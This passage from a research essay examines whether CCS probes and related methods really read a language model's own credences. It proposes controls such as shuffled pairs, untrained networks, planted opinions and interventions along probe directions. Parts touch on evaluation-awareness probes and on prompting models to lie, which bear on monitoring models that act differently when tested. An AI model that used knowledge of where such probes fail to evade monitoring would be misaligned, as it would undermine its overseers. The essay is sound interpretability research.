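Schouten and Bloem's exact version of CCS already contains a form of this comparison, although they don't describe it that way. One variant divides the sum of (a + b)² over all pairs by the sum of a² + b², where a and b are the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction. Because the "Yes" and "No" positions are each centred on zero, the denominator equals the numerator's average over all possible pairings. For example, suppose the "Yes" texts lie at 2 and −2 and their "No" partners at −2 and 2. With the right partners, a + b is 0 for both pairs, so the numerator is 0. With the partners exchanged, a + b is 4 and −4, so the numerator is 32. The average is 16, which equals the denominator, the sum of the four squared positions.

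The ratio is 0 for a perfectly coherent direction, about 1 for a direction unrelated to the pairing, and 2 for one along which the two halves always move together. A search over thousands of directions on a few hundred pairs will find a low ratio even with random partners. Researchers should therefore compare the best ratio for the real pairs with the best ratio after shuffling the partners, measuring both on new questions.

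Shuffling within topics helps distinguish a probe that reads a credence from one that detects the topic. A probe might output "yes" for every question about companies and "no" for every other question, and on the original T5 the CCS probes of Farquhar and colleagues seem mostly to have done something like this. Such a probe loses its coherence when partners come from anywhere in the dataset, but keeps it when the "Yes" text of one company question is paired with the "No" text of another. A probe that reads a credence should lose coherence in both cases, because the right answers differ within a topic.

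No published study of CCS appears to have shuffled the partners in its contrast pairs. The closest control, in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, replaced "not" with "ttt". The scores got worse only in models whose activations had separated harmful from safe statements. A probe that passes either test is responding to a real opposition in the activations, but that opposition could be between what Alice thinks and what she doesn't.

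### An untrained network

Researchers can also keep the statements and randomize the network's weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* to find out whether a truth direction comes from the trained model or from the probe. They recorded the randomized model's activations on statements about which class an animal belongs to, trained four kinds of supervised probe on 70% of the statements, and tested them on the rest. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0.

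They conclude that simple probes can't construct a truth direction by themselves. This is convincing for accuracy on new statements, though it rests on one small dataset and one layer. The test is also easy to pass, because a network with random weights has learned no facts about animals. Even a probe with enormous capacity would have little information for judging a new statement, just as it would with random truth values.

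The result doesn't carry over to coherence. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a CCS probe on the same random activations could generally reach a near-zero training loss on any few hundred pairs, so the informative comparison is again on new pairs. In an untrained network, the two halves of a pair differ only in the last word, so their activations probably lie close together after centring, and a probe's two outputs will rise and fall together. True pairs might then be even less coherent than shuffled ones. If a CCS probe were just as coherent on new pairs from the untrained network as on those from the trained one, its coherence couldn't come from anything the model had learned.

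How the researchers randomise the network also matters. Bao and colleagues drew new weights for the whole network, Marks shuffled the trained weights in his XOR experiments, and Hewitt and Liang put random layers on top of trained word vectors. If a randomised network keeps its trained word vectors, film reviews would be a harder test than animal classes, because those vectors already distinguish "great" from "awful". Published baselines on untrained networks seem to cover only supervised truth probes. A CCS probe that worked only on the trained network would have found something the model learned, which might be a credence, the sentiment of a text or the opinion of a political party.

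### Random directions and PCA

Researchers have compared CCS with random directions and PCA from early on. If a probe has only fitted its training pairs, its answers to new questions should be no better than those of a random direction. PCA has no random start and no sigmoid to scale up, so if it agrees with CCS on new questions, the answers probably come from the activations.

A baseline is only fair if it goes through the same selection as the probe. Guessing by coin toss on 100 questions averages 54% accuracy if researchers keep the better of the two orientations, as they usually do with CCS. Choosing the best layer, or the best of several runs, raises the baseline further.

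Studies of evaluation awareness score a model by how far the AUROC of its best layer lies from 0.5. Noël scored directions built from randomly flipped pairs, which carry no information about evaluation, in the same way. Across eight combinations of four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values, and beat the published value in two combinations. When a model had to exceed the random average by two standard deviations to pass, one model passed with the first format and two others with the second, so none passed with both.

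Each claim also needs its own baseline. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on six open models and found that all of them separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A control with random probes supported this result. They then tested whether the probe's score for a prompt predicted whether the model would write that it was being tested, as judged by another language model. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better than the probe. A CCS probe could likewise beat random directions at classifying statements but not at predicting how confident the model is, and the second comparison is the one that matters for credences.

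### Fitting the probe again

A probe that reads something in the activations should come out much the same when researchers retrain it. The usual CCS procedure hides variation between runs because it keeps only the run with the lowest loss. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) replaces the consistency term of CCS and chooses among its probes by their confidence, which hides the variation just as much.

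Accuracy is a poor measure of agreement between runs. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the CCS probes of Schouten and Bloem averaged 48% accuracy when trained on activations from the full stop, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. That small spread doesn't show that the probes agreed, because two probes that are each right half the time can give opposite answers to half of the questions. Researchers should compare the answers question by question, and then the probabilities.

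Probes trained on the same pairs from different random starts may agree because they fitted the same quirks in those pairs. Splitting the questions into two halves and training a probe on each is safer. The two probes should agree on most new answers if they read the same feature, but on only about 50% if each just fitted its own training questions. High agreement would not show which feature they read.

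Researchers can also remove the probe's direction and train again, as Roger did with CCS, but the training loss can't show whether the new probe is reading or fitting. With 500 pairs and 4,096 numbers per activation, the centred activations span at most 998 dimensions, and coherence on every training pair imposes at most 499 conditions. That leaves about 499 orthogonal directions along which a probe can generally reach a near-zero loss. Fitting alone could therefore keep the training loss low through hundreds of removals, so accuracy and coherence have to be measured on new pairs.

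Even then, the result of removing directions one at a time is hard to interpret. If performance collapses after the first removal, the model represents the feature along one direction. If it doesn't, several directions may encode the same credence, or several features may correlate with the right answer in that dataset. In Schouten and Bloem's exact version of CCS, the eigenvalues were more spread out on just those datasets where CCS was unreliable. On such a dataset, the choice of a single low-loss probe is close to arbitrary.

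### Planted features and other wordings

The most direct way to catch a probe that reads something other than a credence is to plant a feature in the prompts and test whether the probe sorts new questions by it. Researchers have done this to Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) with random words and with the opinions of a character named Alice. A probe that reads the model's credence should ignore the planted feature, and one that has only fit its training questions should match neither the feature nor the right answer on new questions.

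The way researchers choose which end of a probe's scale means "true" can easily spoil the test. In the experiment where Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, Farquhar and colleagues made this choice using only the other topics. Using all the questions could have flipped some probes' scores and muddled the comparison. Passing the test shows only that a probe resisted the features researchers thought to plant.

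We can change the wording without guessing what the rival feature is. Noël measured how wording affects directions more carefully than anyone seems to have done for CCS. He paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of presenting an ordinary request, wrapped the same tasks in all 36 pairs, and built a direction from each pair on ten small open models. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. That is still far more similar than unrelated directions would be. About 27% of the variance among the directions was common to all the wordings, and nearly all the rest was specific to either the test announcement or the ordinary request.

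Whether larger models scored higher on the probe depended on the wording. Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. It was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. The choice among twelve implementations of the same published method, which differed in details such as which layers to include, affected the score more than the model did.

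These probes use the average difference between labelled groups of prompts, so the numbers don't transfer to CCS. The warning still applies to CCS, because changes of wording have altered its accuracy too. Nobody seems to have published a similar table of cosines for CCS directions, or checked whether CCS's probabilities, not just its answers, stay stable when the wording changes.

Stability within one wording can therefore be very misleading. Splitting the data into halves, as in the previous test, would have given Noël an almost perfect score for each of 36 quite different directions. He estimates that comparing models would take about nine wordings, on a generous assumption about how much the models differ, and recommends publishing the score for each wording. For CCS, it would also help to train a supervised probe on each wording, as Laurito and colleagues did.

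Noël also found that a simple word-counting classifier could predict the labels from the prompts, without any activations, with an AUROC of 0.993. CCS datasets need the same check. For film reviews, a classifier on combinations of the review's words with the answer word would show how much of CCS's accuracy could come from the word matches that Marks described.

### Axioms left out of training

CCS trains on one law of probability, so researchers can test its probes on the others. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, and for any two statements

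P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

The researchers train the probe without conjunctions or disjunctions, then run it on both and measure how far its outputs break the rules of probability, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than either A or B alone. A fitted probe should break these rules often. If its outputs for A, B and "A and B" were unrelated, "A and B" would get the lowest of the three only about a third of the time.

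The conjunction rule constrains only the order of the credences, so it still holds if we multiply all the log-odds by the same positive number, and a probe with the wrong scale can pass it every time. But the sum rule is sensitive to scale. Suppose the credences are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.3 for both and 0.8 for at least one, so the first two and the last two each add up to 1.1. Doubling the log-odds changes the credences to 0.69, 0.50, 0.16 and 0.94, and the sums become 1.19 and 1.10.

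Some examples don't expose the problem. For two fair coins, the credences for heads on the first, heads on the second, heads on both and heads on at least one are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. Doubling the log-odds gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, so the first two and the last two still each sum to 1. A lazy probe that gives 0.5 to every statement also passes, as does any probe that classifies clear-cut facts correctly with values near 0 or 1. The test needs statements about which the model is unsure, and it needs questions with three exclusive answers to catch the lazy probe.

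*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* has come closest to testing CCS this way. Its polar consistency metric compares the outputs for a statement with those for its opposite, which the loss doesn't connect directly. According to the paper, the scores are "not probabilities in a classical sense" and may not sum to one across contradictory statements.

The fuller tests have involved supervised probes. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, though success meant only an AUROC above 0.5. Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes classified statements about cities with 99% accuracy in the same Llama-2-7B model, so a high score on one dataset doesn't rule out failure on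 negations. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes trained on single statements also separated true conjunctions from false ones, but did less well with disjunctions on half of the topics. AUROC measures ranking, so none of these results test the sum rule. Dies and colleagues did test the sizes of the probabilities with the inequalities they checked.

Hess and Levine propose training on more of the axioms, but the probe may satisfy any axiom in the loss through its own weights. Some axioms would have to be left out of the loss to test whether the coherence comes from the model.

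A probe that passes might still be reading somebody else's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect that extra consistency conditions would eliminate features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people. They think language models probably represent the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. It used control tasks to rule out spurious correlations and found structured representations of other people's beliefs in language models. These representations improved with model size and fine-tuning but were brittle when the prompt changed. A probe that reads the model's own credences could also fail, because those credences may be incoherent.

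### The tests compared

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts on new questions, except where an entry mentions training. "None known" means that we know of no published example for CCS.

| Test | Reading a credence | Reading another feature | Fitting | Use on CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer per city or topic | Real task far ahead of control | Same | Control nearly as good as real task | None known; supervised probes only |
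| Random partners | Coherent only with right partners | Same, but a topic feature survives shuffling within topics | Incoherent with any partners | None known; "ttt" control is the nearest |
| Untrained network | Accuracy at chance, coherence lost | Same, unless the feature is in the wording | Low training loss in both networks, incoherent on new pairs | None known; supervised probes only |
| Random directions | Probe clearly better | Better if the feature goes with the right answer | No better | Yes |
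| PCA | Similar answers if credence is prominent | Similar answers if the feature is prominent | Agreement only by chance | Yes |
| New random starts or separate halves of the data | Same answers, similar numbers | Same | Different answers | Yes for random starts |
| Removing the first direction | Coherence drops, or further directions give the same answers | Another feature may take over | Training loss stays near zero for hundreds of rounds | Yes |
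| Planted feature | Answers don't follow it | Answers follow it if the probe reads it | Answers match neither feature nor truth | Yes |
| New wording or dataset | Answers and numbers hold | Depends on the feature | Neither holds | Yes, for the answers |
| Axioms left out of training | Hold about as well as the model's credences do | May hold for a person's beliefs, less likely for sentiment | Fail | Partly, for negation |

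### A full set of tests on one probe

In an example with invented figures, a CCS probe trains on 600 pairs about geography, history and companies, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The training loss is 0.002, and the probe answers 84% of 400 new questions correctly.

A second probe trained with the partners shuffled also reaches a loss of 0.002, so the original probe's low training loss is not evidence that it reads credences. On new pairs, the original probe's consistency term averages 0.05 with the right partners, 0.31 with random partners and 0.29 with random partners from the same topic. The probe is therefore responding to individual questions, not just their topics. A new probe trained on an untrained copy of the network also reaches a training loss of 0.002, but it answers only 51% of new questions correctly and has a consistency term of 0.40 on them. Fitting therefore can't explain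 most of the coherence that the original probe shows on new pairs.

Random directions, chosen and scored in the same way, average 58%, and PCA reaches 82%. So the direction is prominent, and CCS wasn't needed to find it. Probes from separate halves of the training data agree on 93% of the new answers, but their probabilities for the same question differ by 0.12 on average, which is a lot for credences.

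The researchers then add an opinion from Alice to each prompt, right or wrong at random. Accuracy drops to 80%. The probe's answers match hers 54% of the time, compared with about half the time for a probe unaffected by her opinion, so the effect is small. Three of four wordings give accuracies between 81% and 84%, but one gives 66%, a real failure that the researchers report along with the other results. A supervised probe stays near 90% on all four.

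The last control uses questions with three mutually exclusive answers, chosen so that the model is unsure. The probe's probabilities for the three answers add up to 0.74 on average rather than 1, so it is overconfident. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a correction, and found that halving every log-odds brings the average sum to 1.00. The same correction gives 0.98 on the other half. It also leaves an average difference of 0.03 between the two sides of the sum rule for new pairs of uncertain statements.

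The corrected numbers behave like credences, and their scale was set without labels. They could be the model's own credences, or those of the kind of well-informed author whose text the model is predicting. To tell which, the researchers would need questions that such an author would get confidently wrong but the model has worked out correctly.

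## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pass all of those controls even if no later layer uses the information it reads. The controls compare the probe's numbers with right answers, planted features and the laws of probability, but they don't alter the model's activations to see whether its behavior changes.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a truth probe that made no errors, but notes that a perfect score shows only that a linear map can recover the answer, not that the model uses it. A follow-up experiment pushed the activations along the probe's direction in prompts that involved a rival. When the true answer was 0, the model never answered truthfully, whichever way the activations were pushed. This null result doesn't settle whether the model uses the direction, because the paper treats the remaining trials as the decisive test.

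### Changing an activation and rerunning the model

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change an activation along it partway through the computation, run the later layers, and compare the output with the original. Let h be the activation, d the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and s the activation from a different text. The position of h along d is the dot product h·d. The table shows three common interventions.

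| Intervention | New activation | New position along d |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by an amount α | h + αd | h·d + α |
| Patching from another text | h + (s·d − h·d)d | s·d |
| Ablation | h − (h·d)d | 0 |

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), so h's position along d is 2. Ablation turns h into (0.8, −0.6), at position 0. Steering h by −4 gives (−0.4, −2.2), at position −2. Both change only the part of the activation along d. If d encodes the model's belief in a statement, then after this steering a model that believed the statement should behave as if it were false.

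Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran the best-known test of whether a model uses a direction that tracks truth. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated the test on Llama-2-13B. The direction was the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones, taken at layer 14 from plain and negated statements about cities. Adding it to the activations of false statements closed 88% of the usual gap between the model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" scores, and subtracting it from those of true statements closed 98%. Marks and Tegmark had reported 85% and 97%.

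This is strong evidence that the model uses something along that direction when it classifies statements. But the direction came from labels, and the model only had to choose between two words, so a direction that only made the word "TRUE" more likely would give the same result. Bao and colleagues cite the original experiment as evidence that truth directions can be causal, but they didn't test their own directions and say it is unclear whether truth probes are causal.

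A probe can also read something that the model fails to express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) argues that language models can encode which of two things causes the other even when their yes-or-no answers don't reflect it. The paper tests the link between the encoding and the answer by patching a single number between the question of whether one thing causes another and the same question reversed, then checking whether the answer flips.

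### What a belief needs besides coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein criticised CCS for learning features unrelated to truth. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposes four requirements for a representation to count as a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

Accuracy means the extracted numbers are mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to be right, because true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. Coherence means the numbers roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and cover combinations of sentences as well as single ones. Uniformity means one decoding method works across subjects, so a direction that pointed towards "true" for cities and "false" for arithmetic would fail. Use means the model relies on the representation to work out what to write, as a person relies on a belief.

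Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's credences, because many other features are coherent too. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is being true in some other possible world. If we assign 1 to every sentence that is true in a world like ours except that Paris is in Spain, and 0 to the rest, the numbers obey every law of probability, including those for conjunctions and disjunctions. Adding more laws to a probe's training therefore can't rule this feature out. They also mention what most Westerners believe, which is only roughly coherent, since most Westerners may believe neither a statement nor its negation.

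Training a probe for coherence removes the need for labels, but it also removes most of coherence's value as evidence that the probe reads a belief. Suppose that, among probes trained on labels, 80% of those that read a belief would pass a coherence test, as would 10% of those that read something else. Passing would then raise the odds that a probe reads a belief eightfold. Among probes trained for coherence, perhaps 99% and 95% would pass, so passing would barely change the odds.

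Accuracy likewise loses its value as evidence when a probe is trained for it. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negations. The evidence therefore has to come from the requirements that training didn't reward. For CCS, which is trained for coherence, these are accuracy, uniformity and use.

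It is hard to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief, because we don't know how changing a belief should change the output. The test is simpler for grammar. If we edit the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". A false belief could affect the output in many ways, depending on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at advice. If we push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper to someone going out in the rain, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

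### From a premise to a conclusion

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and two colleagues tested something close to this. Their prompts contained a premise and then a hypothesis that the premise either supported or contradicted. In one example, the premise was that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly described a picture the model was told to imagine. The hypothesis was that the children were wet, and the researchers made a contrast pair by labelling it correct in one copy of the prompt and incorrect in the other. In other versions, they called the premise incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated one, scrambled its letters or left it out.

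The table shows their results for CCS on Llama-2-7b, at the layer where the probe was most accurate in each setting. They used picture descriptions and school science questions, and trained the probes either without premises or with affirmed ones. The last two columns give the effect of a scrambled or unrelated premise divided by the effect of the real one. Ideally, this ratio is zero.

| Data and training texts | Accuracy (%) | Supported hypothesis, premise affirmed / denied | Contradicted hypothesis, premise affirmed / denied | Scrambled premise | Unrelated premise |
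|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, no premises | 71 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Science, affirmed premises | 91 | 0.86 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Pictures, no premises | 70 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Pictures, affirmed premises | 92 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The probe's average output without a premise was between 0.50 and 0.52. On the science questions, a probe trained with premises responded sensibly. An affirmed premise raised the probability of a hypothesis it supported to 0.86, and a denied one left it near 0.5. But on the picture descriptions, the same kind of probe gave 0.82 even after the text had called the premise incorrect. Learning that a description of children playing in water is wrong shouldn't make someone 82% sure that the children are wet.

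The model's own opinion of the premise can't easily explain the 0.82, because the model had no access to the pictures and so had nothing on which to base an opinion. For science facts, the model could plausibly have ignored what the text asserted and relied on its own opinion, but here the probe may have responded to how well the premise and hypothesis match in topic. A supervised probe gave 0.90 and 0.81 on the same data, so the problem isn't specific to CCS.

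Irrelevant text also moved the probes. Even in the better settings, a premise made of random letters had about half the effect of the real one, and an unrelated premise had more. The probes could still be reading credences, since the model's own credences could be easily swayed, but their output would then partly measure the surrounding text. The 70% accuracy on pictures without premises in training is also less impressive than it looks, because people can often guess the right label in this dataset from the hypothesis alone.

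Schouten and colleagues then intervened on Llama-2-13b, using the science questions. At layers 8 to 14, they moved the activations of a premise that the text called correct towards "false", by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then measured the probability of the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premise supported became less likely and those it contradicted became more likely, as expected if the model's belief in the premise had changed. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points.

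They describe this result for two supervised methods and for contrast-consistent reflection, their variant of CCS, which looks for a plane across which the two activations of each pair are mirror images. This method performs much like CCS but trains more reliably. Its effect was larger than logistic regression's, so this is some of the best evidence that a direction found without labels affects the model's computation.

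But the same pattern could appear if the push merely garbled the premise. The model would then lose a reason for the supported hypothesis and a reason against the contradicted one, so both probabilities would move towards the middle. A better test is to take a premise labelled incorrect in the text and push it towards "true". This should move the hypotheses' probabilities away from the middle if the model's belief changes, but not if the premise is only damaged. Schouten and colleagues ran this version too, but they discuss only the affirmed premises. Pushing the activations the same distance in a random direction would also help distinguish the two explanations.

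### Testing all four requirements

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested linear probes against all four requirements, using whole activations and single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that held across subjects. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets, was only moderate.

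Steering worked reliably along directions whose numbers were only moderately coherent, so a model can use a direction even when its numbers are not highly coherent. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing beliefs to language models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays. They found the results for single heads particularly encouraging.

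*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated a truth direction common to many subjects from directions specific to one, then intervened along each of them in Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, while the general one made it less truthful. The gains seemed to come from strengthening answers the model already had right rather than correcting wrong ones. The paper suggests that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour.

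Researchers who want one CCS probe for every subject would prefer a direction that tracks truth well in all of them, although that direction may be a summary that the model computes but seldom uses.

### When the intervention itself does the fitting

An intervention can also create the effect it appears to find. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding directions on 29 grammar tasks. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The test replaces the component of one sentence's activation along a direction with the corresponding component from the other sentence, then measures how much the model's preference between the verbs changes. If patching changed the probabilities of "is" and "are" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score would be ln(9 × 4), or about 3.6. A patch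 with no effect scores 0.

Distributed alignment search trains a direction on the model's output until patching along that direction makes the model produce the other sentence's verb. To see how much of its success came from this training, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. They replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary words, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give", and subtracted the effect on these words from the effect on the real ones. The table shows the averages for Pythia-6.9b, an open model.

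| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| K-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The trained method had by far the largest effect, but correcting for the control removed about three quarters of it, leaving less than the linear probe's effect. The method also found effects in an untrained model. This is the same problem as a probe with too much capacity, except that the training fits the model's answer instead of the probe's.

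CCS is less exposed to this problem because its training never uses the model's output. If steering along a CCS direction changes the answers in the predicted way, the direction can't have been fitted to do so. Researchers can still introduce some fitting by trying many layers and steering strengths and reporting the best result. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) guards against part of this. For each combination of probe, model and dataset, it measures the effect at the five layers where the probe classifies best and reports the layer with the median effect.

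Patching along a probe's direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads, because the patch can activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every statement, but later layers would respond if it changed. A probe whose direction is (0.71, 0.71) reads truth perfectly, because only the first entry varies. If we patch along this direction from a true statement, (1, 0), into a false one, (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, so the model's answer may change, even though that entry carried no information about truth.

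*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues that found this illusion in real interventions. A CCS probe could be prone to it. Its training pairs often span only some of an activation's dimensions, and its weights in the rest don't affect the loss. Steering along the weights moves the activation in those other dimensions too. The difference between two average activations doesn't have this problem, because it lies within the space that the activations span.

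### What ablation leaves behind

Researchers often delete a probe's direction and see how much the model's performance drops. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needed the information and no drop as evidence that it didn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because deleting one direction usually doesn't remove the information.

An activation might store the same answer twice, as (y, y). Ablating the first entry leaves (0, y), so a probe that reads that entry fails, but a new probe can read the answer from the second. If the model also relies on the first entry, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it relies on the second, its performance doesn't change even though it needs the information. Roger's 20 successive CCS directions suggest that truth, or something correlated with it, is stored with similar redundancy.

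Jiang trained small networks on tasks with exactly known answers, such as whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. After ablation, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. On a task about nested brackets, one network lost nearly a third of its accuracy while the new probe still scored perfectly.

He then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a limit, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and one about sequences of permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their performance when he deleted a single direction. When he deleted the whole set, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random directions. Two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters lost 89% and 71% on the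 odd-or-even task, although some of the information was still readable.

These were small models and formal tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to truth in large models. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so information in a more complicated form may survive. In one run, the network still solved the task even though no linear probe could find the answer. For CCS, if deleting one direction doesn't change the model's behavior, that is weak evidence that the model ignores what the probe reads. Training a new probe on the edited activations would be an easy way to check whether the information is still readable.

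### Whose belief did the intervention change?

Even a clean, successful intervention may have changed the model's representation of someone else's belief rather than its own credence. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found attention heads where a linear probe could read a story character's beliefs with over 80% accuracy. According to Schouten and colleagues, steering along these directions improved the model's performance on questions about what people believe. Bortoletto and colleagues corrected wrong inferences about other people's beliefs by editing activations. The model uses these representations, but they describe what it thinks other people believe.

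A CCS probe that follows Alice's opinion, as some did in the planted-opinion experiments, could therefore pass a test of use. Steering along its direction might well change what the model predicts Alice will say. To separate her belief from the model's, we need questions on which the two should have different effects. For example, we could tell the model that Alice has to decide whether to drive a lorry over a bridge, then ask what she will do and what it would advise. If the direction encodes Alice's belief that the bridge is safe, steering should change the prediction about her but not the advice. If it encodes the model's own belief, steering should change the advice, and might also change the prediction, because a model that comes to think the bridge is safe may expect her to think so too.

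We can test whether a direction only makes the word "true" more likely by asking the model to lie. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are also useful to a liar. If we ask a model to lie about where Paris is and then flip its belief, it should accidentally tell the truth. A direction for belief should therefore push the answer in opposite ways depending on whether the model is lying, while a direction for the word "true" would push it the same way in both cases.

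Neither test would show that the probe's numbers are the right size, because the researcher chooses how strongly to intervene. Suppose a model gives wet streets a probability of 0.9 if it has rained and 0.2 if it hasn't. Raising its credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6 should raise its credence in wet streets from 0.41 to 0.62. If steering moved the probe's output for rain from 0.3 to 0.6 but the model's stated probability of wet streets rose only to 0.45, the probe's scale would probably be wrong, or the model wouldn't be using the number as a probability. No published study seems to have run this comparison with a consistency-trained probe.
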